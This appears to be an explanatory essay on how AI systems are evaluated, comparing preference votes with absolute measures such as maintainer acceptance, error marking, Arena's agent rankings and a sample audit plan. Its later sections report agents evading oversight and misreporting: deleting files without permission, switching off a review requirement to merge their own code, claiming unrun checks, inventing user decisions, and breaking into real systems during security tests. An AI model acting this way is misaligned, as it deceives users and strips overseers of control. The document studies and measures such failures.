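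Models that scored higher on standard coding tests generally made programmers more productive, but a large gap in scores did not produce an equally large gap in productivity. Signs of preference, such as accepting a suggestion, did not track productivity; a programmer can accept a suggestion quickly and then spend much longer repairing it.

This is evidence against using acceptance rates as a stand-in for usefulness, but it is weaker evidence about pairwise votes, because nobody in the study compared two models' answers side by side. The study also covered seven models, which is few for a correlation, and all of them are now obsolete.

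A trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed, even after using it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer.

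The developers may have had good reasons to like working with AI, such as finding it less tiring. But if asked to vote on whether AI made them faster, most would presumably have been wrong.

The slowdown itself is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial that began in August 2025. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. By then, developers may well have been right that AI saved them time.

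### When the tests pass and the maintainers refuse

Absolute measures can mislead too. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives AI agents real bugs from open-source projects and counts a bug as fixed if the agent's change passes automated tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers decide what goes into a project's code.

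Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. They also approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted, but METR had already adjusted its estimate of one half for this strictness. On average, the benchmark's scores were about 24 percentage points higher than the rate at which maintainers would have accepted the work.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and a chance to revise, so some of the rejected changes were probably close to acceptable. Even so, anyone who read the benchmark score as a success rate would have seriously overestimated how often the agents succeeded. Human judgment was stricter than the benchmark in this case, but people were judging whether each change was acceptable, not which of two changes was better.

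### What raters could see, and for how long

Sorting the studies by the conditions of judgment helps to explain why their results differ.

| Study | What people could see | Time for each judgment | Did preference match performance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Both agents' files, the brief and a professional's version | 17 minutes on average | Mostly, on the order of the agents |
| GDPval | The request, its reference files and two finished pieces of work | Over an hour | Partly, since the favourite was not the most accurate |
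| RealHumanEval | A suggestion or chat answer in the middle of a task | Usually moments | No |
| METR's first trial | Their own finished work, but not how long it would have taken the other way | Up to the whole task | No |

More time seems to help when raters have files to open and figures to check, but it isn't enough by itself. METR's developers spent far longer with their work than any other raters and still misjudged its speed. The raters in Virdi and Pu's layout study could see the target and needed only seconds to reach similar verdicts.

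The developers needed to know how long each finished task would have taken under the other condition, but they could not observe this. METR could estimate it only by assigning AI at random and timing the work.

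## Ways to join comparisons with absolute measures

Researchers have several ways to add absolute information to preferences. METR timed randomly assigned tasks. Some studies keep the comparisons but hold one side constant, while others count errors, acceptances or failures instead of collecting votes.

### Fixed reference outputs

The smallest change is to compare every system with the same stored outputs. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) does this for translation between Japanese and English. It uses a fixed set of translations of 70 texts by 20 models, called anchors. A new system translates the same texts, and an AI judge compares each translation with the 20 stored versions of that text. The 1,400 comparisons cost about $7.

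Lin and Lensenmayer then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the new system's results together with the stored results among the anchors. They never put two new systems into the same fit, so a system's score can't change because a competitor has arrived or retired. Finally, they convert the score to a scale from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × σ(θ − average θ)

The average covers the anchors and the new system. Equal score gaps on this scale do not reflect equal differences in strength. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9.94 and GPT-4o 9.12, a gap of 0.82, so Gemini should win 94% of comparisons between them. In the middle of the scale, a gap of 0.45 between two weaker models means a win rate of only 54% for the higher-scoring one.

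Scores stay comparable over time only if the judge, its instructions and the code stay the same too. Anchors also become less useful as systems improve. Lin and Lensenmayer chose theirs in 2025 to cover win rates from about 2% to 96%, but a much stronger system would beat nearly all of them nearly every time. The difference between winning 98% and 99% would then come down to 14 comparisons. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also an anchor, and it ranks second behind a larger model from the same family. The judge's verdicts were comparable to those of bilingual native speakers on some of the texts, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a preference for models from its own family.

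A score of 9 still doesn't mean that a translation is fit to publish. Lin and Lensenmayer designed the test to choose between two good translations, so they didn't need to label any anchor as acceptable. Such a label would tie the scale to an absolute standard. Suppose experts find that one anchor's translations are publishable for 90% of texts, and a new system beats that anchor on 80% of texts. The anchor's translations are unpublishable for only 10% of texts, so the new system beat a publishable translation on at least 70%. If anything better than a publishable translation is also publishable, at least 70% of the new system's translations are publishable.

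The true share could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, a wide range for a publisher. That range also holds only if raters don't prefer a graceful mistranslation to a clumsy but correct version. Asking whether each output is acceptable, with a professional's version alongside as in the Remote Labor Index, is much more direct.

### Counting errors in translations

In 2017, the WMT campaign replaced pairwise ranking with direct assessment as its main human measure. Annotators scored each translation from 0 to 100. The scores were absolute, but nobody could tell from a 72 whether the translation contained a wrong name or merely read stiffly.

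In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators mark individual errors in the output of leading WMT systems. The translators could see the whole document and used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that sorts errors by type and severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 25 for a translation that bore no relation to the original.

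Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take one tablet twice a day. Translation A reads smoothly but tells them to take two tablets once a day, a major error with a 5-point penalty. Translation B gets the dose right but contains three awkward phrases, with a total penalty of 3 points. A hurried rater might well vote for A, even though B has the lower penalty.

The experts' ranking differed substantially from that of WMT's crowd workers. The crowd workers had rated some machine systems about as highly as human translators, while the experts rated the human translations clearly higher. Expertise and context probably explain part of this difference, along with the error marking.

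Marked errors can also give an actual error rate, such as the share of documents with at least one major error. The total penalty is less informative, because 5 points can mean one major error or five minor ones. The weights also depend on judgment. A wrong dose and a wrong paint colour may both count as major, so a hospital would need its own categories.

The main drawback is that expert annotation is slow and expensive. In 2024 WMT adopted a cheaper version, in which annotators highlight each error and label it minor or major, without naming its type, and then give an overall score. Language models can also mark errors this way, but they may miss errors that a translator would catch.

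Comparisons remain useful when nearly every output is acceptable. On Lin and Lensenmayer's texts, the top six anchors all scored between 0.87 and 0.89 on COMET, an automatic metric that scores translations one at a time, but the pairwise scores separated them clearly. A publisher could use marked errors to rule out unsafe systems, then use comparisons to choose among the rest.

### Acceptance standards

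Programming already has a standard of acceptability, since a project's maintainers either merge a proposed change or refuse it. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. This addresses METR's finding that changes can pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified without satisfying the maintainers. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the highest in its comparison.

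Unless maintainers review every new change themselves, such a test needs a substitute for their judgment. That substitute can become too lenient as models improve, as the Remote Labor Index's AI judge did.

An average acceptance rate also doesn't show how consistent a system is. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, the company's own version of FrontierCode has 132 tasks and averages the results of three attempts at each. An average of 50% could mean that an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the others, or that it has an even chance on each attempt at every task. In the second case, three attempts would produce at least one good change 87.5% of the time. Retrying is worthwhile only for the second agent, and only if someone can recognise the good change.

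The same approach works outside programming. In *ShellBench*, Ewington-Pitsos (2026) built 100 everyday tasks from more than 10 million user requests and placed them in workspaces with messy files and conflicting data. He graded each attempt for correctness and safety. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%, but Astra's estimated token cost per successful attempt was nearly six times Sol's.

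The 1.1-point gap between the two models is too small to show which is better, since another 100 tasks could easily reverse it. The 62.5% matters more to a buyer because it means that even the best model failed more than a third of the time. How well that figure predicts results on the buyer's own work depends on how closely that work resembles the 100 tasks.

### Agent Arena

Fixed tasks can't cover everything people ask of agents. Arena's agent ranking, released in June 2026, uses the tasks people bring to the site. Arena counted about 160,000 tasks in one week, and writing code was the largest category at 17.5%. Arena randomly assigns a model to each session and measures what happens. At launch, it used five signals to do this.

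| Signal at launch | What Arena measured | Where the verdict came from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The last time the user clicked approve or disapprove on a task | The user |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered complaints | The user |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | The user |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed after one failed through its own fault | The computer |
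| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | The computer |

Random assignment gives each model a similar mix of jobs and users. Ordinary usage data can't ensure this, because people who choose their own models might give the hardest jobs to the one they trust most, which would lower its success rate.

Arena calls its result a treatment effect, a term from medical trials. For each signal, it is the difference between the average outcome with a given model and the average outcome under a baseline, which is usually an equal mix of all the models. With M models, and only the model varying, the calculation comes down to

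effect of model m = Ȳₘ − (Ȳ₁ + Ȳ₂ + … + Ȳ_M) / M

where Ȳₘ is the average outcome in sessions that used model m. Recent sessions count for more, so that the ranking keeps up with a changing set of models and tasks. At launch, Arena averaged the effects across the five signals to get one figure, "net improvement".

Suppose three agents succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of sessions. Relative to their average, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points, the same as for three agents that succeed in 30%, 20% and 10% of sessions. Net improvement therefore doesn't show the level of performance, just as a Bradley-Terry score doesn't, and it also falls for every existing model when a stronger one joins. On 13 August, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 first with +12.19%, at $1.78 per task, but those figures don't show how often it finished the job. Unlike votes, the sessions contain that information, so publishing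 the average outcomes next to the effects would solve the problem.

Two of the original signals rewarded agents for fixing mistakes but not for avoiding them. Steerability counted only what happened after a correction, so an agent that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 would have scored 90%, while one that made two and fixed one would have scored 50%. Since 30 September, Arena has scored every turn it can judge, so an agent gets credit for being right the first time. Bash recovery gave no credit to an agent whose commands never failed. In October, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command and had an AI judge decide which failures were the agent's fault.

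### The November revision

Arena revised the method again on 18 November, and its agent rankings now use numbers that look like Elo points. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, combines four signals from about 1.06 million sessions and 69 models: task completion, praise versus complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Calls to nonexistent tools are no longer a signal.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 1,487, which is 107 points above second place. On the Elo scale, a gap of that size would mean winning 65% of comparisons between the two. But the ranking page gives no formula linking its scores to the signals or to a chance of winning, so the gap can be read only as a difference on an index.

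The separate signals are more useful than the index. On task completion, Fable 5.2 scores 1,338, slightly below Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1,346. If the index is any kind of average of the four signals, Fable's large lead on it must come from the other three. The typical task costs $33.11 with Fable and $8.38 with Sonnet. On these figures, a buyer who mainly wants coding jobs finished has little reason to pay about four times as much for Fable.

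Most of the signals still depend on users' approval. Praise and steerability do by definition, and task completion does too if it works the way confirmed success did at launch. Users can only approve of what they notice, and many never click.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of sessions, and users approve 10% of its successes and disapprove of 30% of its failures. Approvals then come from 8% of sessions and disapprovals from 6%, so the agent's apparent success rate, the share of ratings that are approvals, is only 57%. A second agent succeeds just as often but hides half of its failures, so users don't object to those. Its disapprovals drop to 3% of sessions, and its apparent success rate rises to 73%. Random assignment makes the two agents' jobs comparable, but it doesn't remove the advantage the second agent gains by hiding failures.

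### Reading the transcripts

One remedy is to check the full record of a session for failures, whether or not the user complained. In October 2026, Arena published an Alignment Index that compares 27 models across about 90,000 real agent sessions. It covers three types of failure: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. For example, agents had deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they never ran. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the models with the highest scores, and newer generations generally did better.

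Arena presents the index as a measure of how well models "act in line with human intent". The index comes closer to measuring this than a vote on the finished file does, because it covers what the agent did along the way. But an agent can avoid all three failures and still not do what the user meant. For example, the program that merged the shop owner's mailing list lost the opt-outs without any unauthorised action or lying.

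The research organisation Transluce has published its counting method in more detail. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers two behaviours, looked for in about 8,600 coding sessions. One was overselling, in which the agent gives the user a more positive impression than the evidence supports. The other was monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its own work without permission. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

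| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public collection | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own coding agents | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one severe case, a project required an approving review before anyone could merge new code. The agent switched off that requirement, merged its own work and switched the requirement back on. It told the user only that the tests had passed and it was merging. In another, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers, and the agent recorded a specific decision for each as though the user had made it.

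The headline rate of about 2% holds only for the public sessions. Across both collections, each behaviour's rate is closer to 1%. One person's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that person had written explicit review rules that the agents could break. The rate therefore depends heavily on whose sessions are in the sample, and a confidence interval that treats every session as independent is too narrow.

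Zhang warns against using the results to compare models, because each model worked on a different set of jobs. Assigning models at random, as Arena does, avoids this problem, and so does giving every model the same requests. Arena used the same requests for every model in a safety ranking it released on 3 December 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). It picked 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models, in an environment with no internet access.

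On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax's model complied at least once in five tries with 68.3% of the requests. That figure would have been about 95% if every request had the same 44.2% chance of compliance on each try, so the model must refuse some requests reliably and comply with others often. In 29.5% of cases, models refused after they had already started to act. A rater who saw only the final reply would have counted these cases as refusals.

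### When the judge miscounts

AI judges decided what counted as a failure in both Zhang's study and Arena's safety ranking. For rare failures, even a good judge can produce a poor count. If p is the true share of sessions with a failure, then

share flagged = p × (share of failures caught) + (1 − p) × (share of clean sessions flagged)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions. If an agent fails in 2% of sessions, the judge flags 1.6% + 0.98% = 2.58% of them, and more than a third of those flags are false. If another agent fails in 0.5% of sessions, the judge flags about 1.4%, so the flag rates differ by less than a factor of two even though the failure rates differ by a factor of four.

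Zhang's team concentrated on preventing false alarms. They refined the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, checked severe cases by hand, and had a second model argue that each severe case was innocent before ruling on it. Reviewing flagged sessions can't recover the ones the judge never flagged. Zhang found that the judges had most trouble with lies of omission, where the agent leaves out something the user needed to know, so the published rates for those sessions are more likely to be too low than too high.

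To find missed failures, people have to check a large random sample of unflagged sessions. If they check 300 and find no failures, up to 1% of unflagged sessions could still contain one. If the judge has flagged only 2% of sessions, the true total could therefore be about 3%.

A search can also miss failures because it leaves out the transcripts that contain them. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan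 picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

### A plan for one deployment

Suppose a housing association receives 2,000 repair requests a month and wants an AI agent to answer tenants and book tradespeople. Its managers first define serious errors, such as booking the wrong trade, disclosing a tenant's details or treating a gas leak as routine. They decide that the agent must make serious errors in fewer than 0.5% of requests.

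They begin with comparisons, which are quick. Four systems each answer 200 past requests. Without knowing who wrote what, staff compare each answer with the one the association actually sent, and record whether the AI's answer contains a serious error. At three minutes each, the 800 comparisons take 40 hours. The results might look like this:

| System | Preferred to the original reply | Serious errors in 200 |
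|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 9 |
| B | 58% | 1 |
| C | 55% | 2 |
| D | 41% | 1 |

The win rates have margins of about seven points either way, so they can't separate A, B and C, but they do show that D writes weaker replies, which rules it out. A is also ruled out, because nine errors in 200 point to a true error rate of at least 2%, well above the 0.5% limit. B and C remain, but one or two errors in 200 can't show that either is below that limit.

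The managers therefore audit B and keep C in reserve. B handles a larger random sample of past requests in a copy of the booking system, and checkers read the full record of what it did. The checkers also receive some records with planted errors, and catch 90% of these.

The association could require a run of jobs without a failure, like the 3,000 needed to show that an error rate is below 0.1%. If checkers catch 90% of errors, about 670 such jobs would be enough for a 0.5% limit. But a system with a true error rate of 0.1% would fail that test nearly half the time by chance. A better design is to check 1,400 jobs and allow up to two serious errors. A system at the 0.5% limit would have only a 5% chance of passing, while one at 0.1% would pass 87% of the time.

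Emergencies need their own sample. If they make up 3% of requests, only about 42 will be among the 1,400, and B could recognise all 42 yet still miss as many as 7% of emergencies overall. So the association adds 300 past emergencies. If B recognises all of them, and the checkers make no mistakes on so simple a point, the rate of missed emergencies is below 1%.

Once B is in use, an AI judge reads every session. Staff check the sessions it flags, plus 100 random unflagged ones each month. They also record later outcomes, such as whether the right tradesperson arrived and whether the tenant had to write again within two weeks. A single missed emergency leads to an immediate review. For other serious errors, the managers agree to suspend the agent if staff find six or more in flagged sessions in a month. If the judge catches 80% of these errors, this rule would stop an agent with an error rate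 at the 0.5% limit in about four months out of five, and an agent with a rate of 0.1% in fewer than one month out of 100.

When the supplier offers a new version of the model, the association can assign half of a month's requests to each version at random. With 1,000 requests per version, it would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat messages from 10% to 14%, but almost no chance of detecting a doubling in serious errors from 0.1% to 0.2%. The new version should go through the audit before the trial begins, also because tenants shouldn't be exposed to an unaudited version.
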